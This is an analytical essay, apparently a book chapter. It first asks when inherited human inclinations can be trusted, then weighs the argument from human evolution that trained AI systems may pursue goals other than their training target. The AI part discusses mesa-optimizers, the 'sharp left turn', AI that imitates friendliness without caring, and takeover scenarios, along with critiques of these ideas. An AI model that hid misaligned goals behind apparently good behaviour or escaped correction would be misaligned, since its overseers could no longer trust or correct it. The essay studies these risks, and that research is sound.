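The clearest growth is in religious groups that raise their children to have large families. Clark and colleagues report that the ultra-Orthodox share of Israel's Jewish population rose from 1 per cent in 1948 to 21 per cent in 2020, and that the Old Order Amish population in North America doubles about every 20 years. The future growth of both groups depends on keeping their members and their customs. About 15 per cent of each Amish generation leaves, and ultra-Orthodox fertility has already begun to decline.

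## When to trust an inherited inclination

A couple who want two children may learn that people with an inherited tendency to have four will leave more descendants. This fact about future populations gives them no reason to want more children. Yet people often draw similar conclusions about what to value. Some decide that a taste or an intuition is obsolete because it evolved among hunter-gatherers, while others decide that it must be wise because it has lasted so long.

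### Three verdicts

A person who calls an inclination mismatched might mean that it lowers fitness, works against what its owner wants, or leads to false beliefs. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Contraception lowers fitness but helps people live as they want. An inclination can also raise fitness while making people worse off. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest that sexual jealousy, status envy and anxiety may have been essential to reproductive success in the past, although they cause a great deal of suffering. If so, these emotions were bad for people even in the environment where they evolved, and the harm they do now is not evidence that the environment has changed.

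Whether an inclination is good for someone is a separate question from whether the belief behind it is true. Sweetness is still an accurate sign that ordinary cola contains sugar, so someone who drinks too much of it isn't mistaken about what is in the can. An amateur violinist who overrates her talent is mistaken, but her false belief may keep her practising and make her life better.

The origin of an inclination doesn't settle any of these questions. Accepting or rejecting something merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Parents probably love their children because ancestors who did so raised more of them, but that is no reason to love them less. A preference doesn't describe the world, so it can't be false. Any preference that replaced it would also come from genes, upbringing or both.

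Origins matter more for beliefs, because they can show whether the process that produced a belief was sensitive to the facts. Falls from cliffs kill people, so selection favoured the belief that they are dangerous. But suppose selection favoured distrust of all strangers because a few were murderers. People would then feel that a particular stranger was hostile whether or not he was, so that feeling would be poor evidence about him.

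The philosopher Sharon Street made a much broader argument of this kind in 2006. She held that selection shaped people's basic moral attitudes without regard to moral truth, so if moral truths exist independently of us, we would have been very lucky to evolve beliefs that match them. Other philosophers dispute this. Even if Street is right, her argument applies to nearly all moral beliefs, so it gives no special reason to distrust the ones someone finds old-fashioned.

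### Three tests for going against nature

Bostrom and Sandberg offer a more practical test. For each proposed way of enhancing healthy people, with drugs or by other means, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" The question works equally well for a decision to resist an inclination. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) compares this question to G. K. Chesterton's advice not to clear away a fence before finding out what it is for.

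Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer. One is changed tradeoffs. Fast-clotting blood saved lives when wounds were common, but now that they are rarer, the added risk of cardiovascular disease matters more. Another is value discordance, where selection favoured something other than what people want. A drug that makes people more compassionate is an example. An unusually compassionate ancestor might have spared enemies who later returned to attack, or helped others at the expense of their own reproduction. Selection would have worked against this greater compassion, but many people today would welcome it.

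The remaining answer, evolutionary restrictions, covers improvements that selection could not reach. People might be healthier without an appendix, but a small appendix becomes inflamed more often than a larger one. Selection may therefore be unable to eliminate the appendix by gradually shrinking it, but a surgeon can remove it in a single operation.

The taste for sugar fits the first answer well, since obesity and diabetes are now greater risks than hunger in rich countries. Bostrom and Sandberg call a sweet tooth "maladaptive" in these conditions, but their evidence is about illness, so it supports the claim that a sweet tooth harms health, not that it reduces reproductive fitness.

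Value discordance gives someone who wants to be healthy at seventy a reason to resist sugar, even if eating it has no effect on how many children they have. But the same person may also value the pleasure of eating it, and Bostrom and Sandberg include "healthy pleasures" among the things that may make a life go well. Evolutionary restrictions add little here, because the changed tradeoff already includes the fact that selection has had too little time to weaken the taste for sugar since it became cheap.

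It remains unclear what to do about the taste for sweet food. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that losing weight carries risks, and suggest that an aversion to particular unhealthy foods might be safer than a general loss of appetite. In the feeding trials, people overate energy-dense food without finding it noticeably more pleasant, so resisting only a sweet tooth might not address the cause of the overeating.

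Value discordance can also become too easy an excuse, because anyone can dismiss an inclination by saying they don't care about fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg guard against this by asking what specific effect of the proposed change would have lowered fitness. If nobody can think of one, the inclination may have a benefit that nobody has noticed.

### Judging probabilities

Habits of thought can be inherited inclinations too. The LessWrong discussion *the evolutionary heuristic and rationality techniques* considers whether evolutionary restrictions apply to them. One participant points out that our ancestors lacked the mathematics of the last 10,000 years. Probability theory is only a few centuries old, and psychologists have studied in great detail how people manage without it.

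In 1978, Casscells and colleagues gave staff and students at Harvard Medical School a problem. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? Only 18 per cent gave the correct answer of about 2 per cent, and 45 per cent answered 95 per cent. Many psychologists saw such results as evidence that people have no natural grasp of probability.

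Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, suspected that the problem's wording caused the errors. Our ancestors never saw a percentage, but they could remember that 5 of their last 20 hunts in a certain canyon had succeeded. A count like this is easy to update after the next hunt, and it shows how many hunts it is based on. Cosmides and Tooby therefore rewrote the problem in counts. One in every 1,000 Americans has the disease, and 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive. They then asked how many of the people who test positive have the disease. In a group of 1,000, the one ill person and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the answer is about 1 in 51.

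They gave each version to groups of 25 Stanford students, and repeated two of them with a second group.

| Version of the problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 12% |
| Counts, with the same figures repeated as percentages | 60% |
| Counts only | 76% |
| Counts, with students constructing a picture of the people involved | 92% |

The new versions also included details that the original left out, such as that the test detects every case of the disease. But when Cosmides and Tooby added missing details without switching to counts, far fewer students succeeded.

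In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested the same idea with 60 students in Salzburg, who each attempted two versions of 15 problems and wrote down their working. They accepted a solution only if both the number and the method were right. The students solved 46 to 50 per cent of the problems when the problems used counts, and 16 to 28 per cent when they used probabilities, depending on how the problem divided up the information.

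One of the problems concerns breast cancer screening. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. The proportion of women with positive results who have cancer is

8/(8 + 95) = 7.8%.

With probabilities, the same calculation becomes

(0.01 × 0.8)/(0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that counts help because they make the arithmetic simpler. In a second study, they described groups of people in percentages, which are also a kind of frequency. Students did no better than with probabilities about one person. This fits their explanation, because both versions require the longer calculation.

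Doctors also benefit from counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46 per cent of physicians found the right answer with counts. Gigerenzer's *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21 per cent could work out the chance of cancer from probabilities. After they were trained to turn probabilities into counts, 87 per cent could work it out.

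Later research has confirmed the benefit of counts but found much lower success rates. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, McDowell and Jacobs combined 35 studies and found average success rates of 24 per cent with counts and 4 per cent with probabilities. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, the rates were 42 and 6 per cent without a tree diagram, and 60 and 22 per cent with one.

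Three quarters of people still fail Bayesian problems stated in counts, which is puzzling if they inherit an ability that needs only the right kind of input. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. They blame schooling, since German textbooks often use probabilities even for problems stated in counts. If they are right, a method learned at school gets in the way of an easier one. But *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes evidence that success drops sharply as soon as a problem takes more than one step of arithmetic, even when each step is trivial, so some people may fail because they don't make the effort.

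The evolutionary explanation also has rivals. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, describe the "nested sets" account, on which counts help because they show how one group fits inside another. Readers can easily see that the 8 women with cancer are among the 103 with positive results. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* points out that the versions with counts already give the two numbers needed for the answer, whereas people given probabilities have to calculate them first. Neither explanation requires an inherited mechanism for handling frequencies. Fenwick and colleagues add that training also improves performance with probabilities, and that a minority of people solve those problems without help.

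The experiments show that people reason much better about some presentations of a problem than about mathematically equivalent ones. They don't show that the difference is inherited, so this is a weaker case of mismatch than the insects on solar panels. Whatever the explanation, anyone interpreting a medical test can reason better by imagining 1,000 people taking it and counting the positive results.

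### Errors that differ in cost

A judgement can be wrong nearly every time and still belong to the best policy. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of someone deciding whether to walk past a tree that may hide a predator. Let p be the probability that a predator is there, m the loss if it is, and c the cost of a detour. If the detour is completely safe, it is the better choice whenever

pm > c.

Suppose a detour does 1 unit of harm, the loss does 200, and p is 1 in 100. Over 100 trips, the detours would do 100 units of harm, while walking past the tree would do 200 on average. The detours are worthwhile, although 99 of them avoid nothing.

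In 2000, Martie Haselton and David Buss called this idea error management theory. It extends the smoke detector principle from bodily defences to judgements about the world, including other people's intentions.

Selection could have produced this kind of caution by making people overestimate the danger, or by making them quicker to act on the same estimate. Cosmides and Tooby stress the difference between believing something and acting as if it were true. A doctor might treat every woman who tests positive for cancer while believing that a fifth of them are healthy. Cautious behaviour alone therefore does not show that a person has a false belief, or that selection favoured one.

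A bias isn't proof of mismatch, just as the water fleas' unneeded armour wasn't. Mismatch requires a change in the probability of danger or in the harm done by one of the errors. If predators become so rare that p falls to 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 detours lose 10,000 units and prevent an expected loss of only 200. The policy has gone from good to very bad, but an observer who recorded only how often the person was wrong would hardly notice, because the share of unnecessary detours has risen only from 99 to 99.99 per cent.

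### Snakes, guns and rivers

Whether the inherited fear of snakes is outdated depends on where someone lives, though it is the standard example of a fear that has outlived its usefulness. In the United States, snakes kill about five people a year and road crashes kill about 40,000, yet many more people seem to be terrified of snakes than of cars. Worldwide, snakebites still kill around 100,000 people a year, mostly in rural parts of Asia and Africa.

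The best evidence that evolution prepared primates to fear snakes comes from experiments, discussed by Rayo and Robson, in which monkeys learned from other monkeys to fear snakes far more easily than flowers. In the original experiments, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka edited videos so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to either a toy snake or flowers. The difference therefore couldn't be due to the monkeys on screen acting more frightened of snakes. But flowers are harmless, so the result doesn't show whether monkeys or people learn to fear new dangers more slowly than snakes.

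Experimenters have tested whether people's learned fear of snakes and spiders lasts longer than their learned fear of modern dangers such as guns, syringes and electrical outlets. In 1981, Kenneth Hugdahl and Ann-Christine Kärker gave people electric shocks while showing them pictures of snakes, spiders or electrical outlets. After the shocks stopped, the fear response to snakes and spiders lasted longer. This became a well-known argument for inherited fears. But in 2018, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments on whether learned fear of snakes and spiders lasts longer than learned fear of neutral things, and only 10 found that it did.

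People also notice modern dangers quickly. In 2001, Arne Öhman and colleagues found that people could pick out a snake or spider among pictures of flowers and mushrooms faster than they could pick out a flower or mushroom among pictures of snakes and spiders. In similar tasks, Isabelle Blanchette and, separately, Elaine Fox and colleagues found that people spotted guns about as quickly as snakes. Guns are too recent for people to have evolved a specific ability to detect them, so either learning can produce the same quick reaction or the reaction depends on danger in general. People may also be calm about cars because they use them every day and feel in control of them, rather than because cars are a recent invention.

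An inherited fear can be a poor guide to which danger is greater. Rayo and Robson's hikers on Baffin Island worry more about bears than rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiker has a 1 in 20 chance of meeting a bear and that 1 meeting in 100 is fatal. Bears then add a risk of 1 in 2,000. If the hiker crosses 40 rivers and each crossing has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being fatal, rivers add about 1 in 125, which is 16 times as much. The fear of bears is useful for deciding whether to approach one, because a meeting with a bear is 50 times as dangerous as a river crossing. But the fear doesn't reflect how often each danger comes up, so it is unreliable for deciding how to spend an hour of preparation.

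### When to override an inclination

A person has a good case for overriding an inherited inclination if they can name the cue it responds to, explain why following that cue no longer serves their aims or never did, and find out whether overriding it leaves them better off. Giving up sugary drinks for a month meets these conditions, and it does little harm if it's a mistake. Suppressing all anxiety for years is much riskier, because anxiety has many causes and some of the dangers it protects against are rare.

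If nobody can explain why an inclination exists, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend great caution but not inaction. For example, people may have already tried changing it many times without harm, which is good evidence that the change is safe, whatever the evolutionary explanation. They also intend their tests to supplement clinical trials, not replace them, which is sensible because evolutionary explanations can be wrong.

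The main limit of this rule is that people have to apply it with explicit reasoning, which can also fail in new conditions. Nearly half of the Harvard doctors and students were badly wrong about a medical test. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. They also note that health authorities have promoted diets and drugs that later proved harmful, often after large trials had seemed to support them.

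If Samuelson and Swinkels are right that strong drives make up for errors people would not discover in time, wrongly overriding a drive will be most serious where the drive is strongest. In their example of a swamp with snakes, someone who reasons their way out of fearing the snakes may take each safe crossing as further proof that the fear was irrational.

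## The argument from human evolution to machines

Someone who gives up sugar for their health is overriding an inherited drive, but not to leave more descendants. People have known for well over a century what selection favours, and hardly anyone has adopted it as a goal. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this as a warning about machines. Their argument has four steps.

1. Natural selection favoured fitness.
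2. It produced humans, who want other things, such as good food, sex and friendship, and who still want them after learning about fitness.
3. Training favours behaviour that scores well on a target that developers choose.
4. So a trained agent may come to want something other than the target.

The comparison rests on the fact that selection and training both act on behaviour and not directly on wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use squirrels to illustrate this in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI. A squirrel that hides nuts by instinct is more likely to survive the winter. So is one that hides nuts because it understands winter and wants descendants, but this requires a far more sophisticated brain, so selection produced the instinct first.

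Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a system so that its output scores better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, like evolution, tends to favour whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour. If people reward a chatbot when they like its answers, helpful and flattering answers can both score well, so the scores alone may not show whether the chatbot wants to help or wants approval.

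This reasoning doesn't strictly need evolution. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, points to another passage from the book's supplements, about an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, since any of these could lead it to paint the barn. Harms thinks the counterparts of enjoying sex in today's chatbots are habits that went along with good scores in training, such as being polite or ending an answer with a question. Human evolution provides a real example of what would otherwise be a theoretical possibility.

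### How the analogy developed

Yudkowsky had already argued in his 2007 essay on taste buds and screwdrivers that organisms do not pursue fitness. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues gave the comparison with machines a technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that do well by some objective. Training searches through possible programs, and the program it finds may itself be an optimizer with its own objective. They call the training process the base optimizer and such a program a mesa-optimizer. In human evolution, selection is the base optimizer and people are mesa-optimizers. A person who decides not to have children may be doing well by their own objective while failing at selection's.

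They also describe an imaginary agent that learns to reach the doors of mazes. If every door in training is red, an agent that tries to reach doors earns the same score as one that tries to reach red things. The two would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. Hubinger and colleagues presented this kind of failure as a risk to investigate and left open how often it would happen.

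Yudkowsky was much more confident in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that even strong selection for a simple, exact target does not produce a mind that pursues that target, and described humans as the only known case of selection producing human-level intelligence. He also stressed that human behaviour served fitness well enough until people became much more capable and their surroundings changed, and that the difference between human goals and fitness became obvious only then.

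Soares made a similar argument that year under the name "the sharp left turn". In a passage quoted in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), he says that apes ate because they were hungry, since they could not reason about fitness. Their descendants became able to reason about it, but they did not start eating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms, which prevent reproduction. Soares concludes that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations while its apparently good goals do not.

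The best-known version of this argument is chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to a student's summary on a Bucknell University course site, the chapter describes an alien who knows how early humans lived and tries to guess what their descendants will most like to eat, but fails to guess ice cream. Sucralose is a more extreme example, since it supplies sweetness without energy.

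Peacocks' tails show that selection can produce strange preferences even without a change in the environment. Once most peahens prefer large, colourful tails, a peahen who chooses a male with such a tail tends to have sons that attract many mates. The preference can therefore spread along with the tail, even if the tail makes a male easier for predators to catch. Someone who knew only that selection favours survival and reproduction would have trouble predicting this.

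Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers could not tell beforehand what training will make an AI want, and that the outcome is "possibly not predictable in principle". The economist Robin Hanson quotes this in a critical review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), along with their warning that an obedient AI might one day invent "its own sucralose version of subservience".

### Three conclusions

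People draw conclusions of very different strength from the analogy:

- **Weak:** an agent's goals can differ from what its training selected for.
- **Middle:** they probably will differ, in ways that are hard to predict.
- **Strong:** in a powerful agent, the difference would be disastrous.

One example is enough to support the weak conclusion, even though people chose that example knowing how it turned out. If humans want things other than fitness, then selecting for something does not guarantee a mind that wants it. Applying this to machines requires only the further assumption that training, like selection, favors agents based on what they do.

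A single example is much less useful for showing that something is probable. Suppose we know nothing about the share of such processes that produce minds with unintended goals, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. One failure raises the expected share from 1/2 to 2/3, and still leaves a 1 in 4 chance that the true share is below one half. Even this update assumes that humans are a case drawn at random, when writers chose them because the outcome made the point. Other animals cannot add to the sample, because none can understand fitness well enough to adopt it or reject it as a goal. Anyone who thinks unintended goals are likely therefore has to rely mainly on an account of how training works, or on experiments with machines.

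Two readers of Hanson's review disagreed about a separate claim, that the differences would be hard to predict. Falk Lieder thought that ice cream, sucralose and contraception were predictable. He argued that an agent with limited abilities needs a way to detect when it has reached a useful subgoal, such as finding energy. Its detector will check only a few features, the ones that mattered in the old environment, so we should expect new objects with the same features to set it off. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for the simple cases, but that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries from first principles.

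The animal evidence suggests that both are partly right. Researchers who knew that many aquatic insects find water by polarized light had good reason to suspect that solar panels would attract them, and pest controllers set traps that rely on similarly predictable mistakes. But people learned these cues by studying the animals, and could not have worked them out from the fact that selection favours fitness. An engineer who knows only an AI's training target is in a similarly poor position to predict its failures, but could predict much more if they could find out what the AI responds to.

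The strong conclusion also requires that the agent become too powerful for people to correct, that its goals conflict with human survival or welfare, and that any concern it acquires for people be too weak or distorted to protect them. The human case offers little evidence for any of these premises, because natural selection has no interests that people could harm and could not inspect an early human and start again.

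In *A lot of people want kids*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whenever a technology has let people get more of what they like at the expense of fitness, people have used it. They expect AIs to treat kindness the same way if AIs care about it only as people care about fitness. Such an AI might invent its own counterpart of contraception, something that satisfies its version of friendliness but is worthless to humans. This is a coherent account of how a small difference could become a large one, but it assumes the point in dispute, that AIs would care about kindness as indirectly as people care about fitness.

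### MacAskill and Gillen

In a short review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill accepted that the analogy shows that an agent in an unfamiliar situation won't automatically do what its developers trained it to do. But he thought it was a bad guide to the difficulty of alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. His main reason was that evolution had no goal of producing beings that would maximize fitness in new environments, whereas developers will try to produce AIs that behave well in them. He listed other advantages that developers have, such as being able to test an AI in many carefully chosen situations.

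MacAskill doesn't think the danger is small. In a discussion of Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he gave 1 to 40 per cent as an example of a "high, but not extremely high" risk of AI takeover. He objected to the book's much stronger claim that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had left out most of the argument. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution and examples from real AI systems to show only that the relationship between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. It then adds that some of these complications are hard to detect and fix, and that some might appear only after an AI has spent a long time learning and deliberating, revised its own goals, or built other AIs. These additional claims lead to the conclusion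 that nobody could remove all the problems with anything like current knowledge. According to the chapter, the situation would be different if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution.

On this reading, Gillen and MacAskill roughly agree on what evolution shows on its own. Gillen thinks most of the differences MacAskill raises bear on whether developers can find and fix bad goals, which the book addresses with separate premises. One critic replied that the book never carefully separates a single round of training from the whole process of developing an AI, and that few readers would understand the argument as Gillen did. This criticism of the book's presentation is fair, but it doesn't refute the version of the argument Gillen describes.

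The human case also supports that version slightly more strongly than MacAskill allows in his summary, because it shows that a difference in goals can stay hidden for a long time. An observer 100,000 years ago would have seen people eat, mate and raise children much as a fitness-maximizer might have done. Only later inventions revealed how much of this behaviour depended on other wants. But the example doesn't show that such differences are undetectable, since an observer who could ask those people what they cared about might have found out sooner.

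### Do humans count as a failure?

This argument assumes that humans departed from what selection favoured, a premise Soares defends with two imaginary offers. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful sights with a mechanism that does everything the enjoyment did for your reproduction, but better. In the other, they offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. A being that wanted only fitness would accept both offers, but nearly everyone would refuse them.

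Yudkowsky and Soares add evidence from ordinary behaviour. Sperm banks pay donors, but men who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay the sperm banks. Most tyrants did not try to use their power to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery and leaves the child healthier and otherwise unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it, which would mean that parents care about their children, not their children's genes.

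Jacob Cannell gave the opposite assessment in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He argued that evolution should be judged by its results, and that humans are an enormous success by that test. He estimated that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species, which is about right if the score is population, since there are more than eight billion people and perhaps a quarter of a million wild chimpanzees. Cannell also says that if intelligence usually made species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had died out, and we have found none.

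He acknowledges a selection effect, because nobody would be asking the question if humans had failed early on. Another reason the missing ruins are weak evidence is that, if only one species on Earth has ever reached this level of intelligence, there were no earlier attempts to leave any.

Critics also objected to population size as a measure of what selection favours. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, and such genes can shrink a population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carriers of a gene always leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene reduces everyone's offspring as it spreads. If p is the share of the population with the gene, non-carriers leave 1 − 0.15p offspring each, and carriers leave 1.05 times as many. The gene spreads at every value of p. When everyone has it, each individual leaves 1.05 × 0.85, or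 about 0.89, offspring, so the population falls by about 11 per cent a generation, towards extinction.

Cannell replied that no reasonable definition of evolutionary success would make humans a failure. He and the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre tried to resolve their disagreement in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. TekhneMakre came to agree that "misaligned with evolution" is a poor description, because evolution has no goals for the long-term future that people could frustrate. TekhneMakre proposed the narrower term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing but produces an agent that pursues another. Humans fit that description regardless of the size of their population.

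Soares and TekhneMakre mostly ask what people want, which is what matters for the weak conclusion, while Cannell mostly asks what happened as a result, which matters more for the strong one. Human wants differed from fitness, yet by Cannell's measure the outcome has so far been very good. TekhneMakre replied that technology gave people power, which for a time also produced more copies of their DNA, but that people will probably abandon those copies when something better becomes available. Cannell called this circular, because it uses a prediction as evidence of a failure that has not yet occurred. Low birth rates in many countries give TekhneMakre's prediction some support, but they don't show that the human population will collapse.

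Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AIs. He thinks a population can serve a goal well even if most of its members do not, because their differences partly cancel out. A single AI that suddenly took over would be more like one medieval person who gained control of the world by magic. Cannell put the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by fitness at 50 to 90 per cent, and he accepted that odds like these would mean a high risk of disaster from AI.

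The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also challenges the premise, arguing that selection concerns inherited traits, not the molecules that encode them. Extra copies of the genome in every cell would be little burden to an animal, but they would not help it leave offspring like itself, so selection doesn't favour them. Human red blood cells even lose their nuclei. The essay adds that most people want a future full of people like themselves, so they are at least partly aligned with what selection favours.

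This is a good reply to the story about replacing DNA. If the treated children could still pass on their parents' traits by some other means, the parents would have lost nothing that selection favours. But the reply doesn't explain why so few men donate sperm, since a donor passes on his traits in the usual way. Wanting humanity to continue is also different from wanting fitness. A neighbour's children can satisfy the wish for humanity to continue almost as well as one's own, but they do little to make one's own inherited traits more common relative to the alternatives.

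Not all the usual examples are failures when measured by fitness, either. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that sucralose moves people closer to evolution's goals. That is plausible for someone who would otherwise drink a lot of sugar. Contraception is a better example of a want that now works against fitness.

### Would the argument condemn our descendants?

Hanson objects that the argument proves too much. In his summary, knowing how a mind formed tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances, so we can't predict what powerful AIs will want, and most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. He replies that selection and culture will change human descendants too. If we divide all future beings into a small group, "us", and a much larger one, "them", and can't predict what the larger group will want, the same reasoning implies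 that it will kill the smaller group and that we should stop the larger group from ever existing. Hanson thinks few people would accept this.

Hanson reports two replies he has heard. Some people told him that AIs may change much faster than human descendants would. He answered that culture changes values quickly too, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the beings experience. Others said human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes people very pliable.

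The first of these answers is too hasty. The speed of change matters to people who have to notice a problem and respond to it, as it did for populations following a moving optimum. When values change over five generations, each generation can argue with the next and influence it, but there may be no time for that if they change within a month. Hanson himself thinks there might be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward some behaviours over others, which would weaken the argument about AI as well.

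*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplements, suggests a further reply to Hanson, although it doesn't mention him. It argues that human friendship and honesty depended on particular features of our evolution. Our ancestors had to cooperate in groups, and they had to seem trustworthy before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Genes can also carry only a limited amount of information, so building a person who really cared about friends was simpler than building one who could fake caring in every situation. Human children inherit the results of this history, but an AI that learns to predict human conversation may understand friendship without acquiring it.

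If this is right, we have reason to expect our grandchildren to care about many of the things we care about, whatever their culture, but no similar reason to expect this of AIs. But the reply relies on knowledge of how a mind formed to predict what that mind will value, so its defenders can't also hold that such knowledge is almost useless for this purpose. The reply also applies only to descendants who keep roughly the brains they inherit. If people redesigned their children's motives, by editing genes or by some other means, Hanson's objection would apply in full.

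## How training and design differ from natural selection

The argument from human evolution treats training as a kind of selection. But training differs from natural selection in what it shapes, who sets the target and how fast it works, and critics think these differences make the comparison invalid. Each difference may count against only some of the argument's three conclusions: the weak one (goals can differ from the training target), the middle one (they probably will) and the strong one (the result would be disastrous).

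### A genome or a network

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes the usual comparison, in which natural selection shapes a brain much as a learning algorithm shapes a program that plays Pac-Man. The comparison is imperfect because a brain keeps learning throughout life. Selection changes the genome, which influences how the brain grows and what it finds rewarding. But selection cannot directly change the connections a person forms through experience, and those connections disappear when the person dies. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will later act.

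Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. Pope thinks no sensible developer would divide effort between learning and selection this way, because it wastes nearly everything the learners discover.

Pope uses the same figures to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, that would equal 120,000 updates for every step of selection, so progress sped up enormously once people could pass on knowledge. AI development doesn't waste learning on a comparable scale, so developers can't get a similar speedup by starting to preserve it. Pope accepts that AI could improve abruptly in other ways, for example if AI systems took over AI research,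 but he thinks human evolution is no guide to how that would go.

On goals, Pope argues that the human case isn't a distribution shift, because nobody alive today learned in the Stone Age. A modern brain starts learning from scratch in a world that already contains ice cream. Our ancestors and we are therefore like two systems that share a design but had different training. Comparing them gives little evidence about what one trained system will do when its surroundings change.

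*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that no genome could guarantee that an adult would want something as abstract as fitness, regardless of its environment. Selection failed to produce such adults much as a developer would fail by choosing only a network's architecture and learning rate and hoping that the right goals would follow.

Pope prefers a comparison with learning in a single human life, in which the brain's reward system corresponds to the reward function and an adult's values correspond to the agent's goals. This predicts that an agent will come to value things that brought reward in its own experience, but need not value reward itself, just as many people refuse to try heroin although they know it would be intensely rewarding. It also predicts that whoever controls the agent's experience has a lot of influence over its values. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and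 Besiroglu, 2025) gives the example of a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest. A child who grows up there will very probably condemn it too.

But upbringing is not a fully reliable method. Adultery was still common in societies that condemned it, and many people abandon the religion their parents taught them. Someone who knew only what newborns find rewarding could not have predicted that people would collect stamps or take drugs to suppress their hunger. The comparison with a human life therefore supports the weak conclusion just as well as the comparison with evolution does.

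How much Pope's objection matters depends on how much of what people want is learned. In CuriousApe11's discussion *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs a system for learning within a lifetime. He contrasts this with the view of Steven Pinker, and of Cosmides and Tooby, that such learning matters less, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that view. The evidence on particular drives is mixed. Newborn babies already like sweet liquids, but laboratory monkeys have to learn to fear snakes. As Pope's account implies, nobody craves ice cream before tasting it, but people like it at first taste partly because of an inherited response to sugar that long predates it.

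Yudkowsky and Soares agree that selection and gradient descent shape different things, but they find this worrying. The If Anyone Builds It supplement on AIs and evolved species points out that human DNA has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. A language model with 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than a thousand times as much. In their view, limited space in the genome favoured real friendliness in humans, whereas a large network has room for many separate patterns of friendly conversation and so could behave well without caring about anyone.

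This shows only that a network could imitate friendliness. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also favours simple solutions to some extent, and nobody knows whether caring or imitation is simpler for a network.

Pope's objection weakens the middle conclusion most, because it removes much of the reason for treating human evolution as an example of training. But it does not show that trained goals will match intended ones. It does not affect the weak conclusion, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts, and it affects the strong one only by making its starting point less certain. The same essay says that direct evidence should now replace the analogy. The average death toll of past wars is a reasonable guide to a war that has not begun, but nobody would use it for a war that observers can study directly.

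### Changing targets

Kaj Sotala makes a different objection in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He argues that selection never had one target. When soot blackened English cities, birds caught more of the pale peppered moths, and dark moths became common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths spread again.

Selection can even run in a cycle. Some bacteria make a poison that kills their neighbours, along with an antidote that protects themselves. Once only protected bacteria are left, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it do better. Then the antidote becomes a waste too, and bacteria lose it, so the poison works again.

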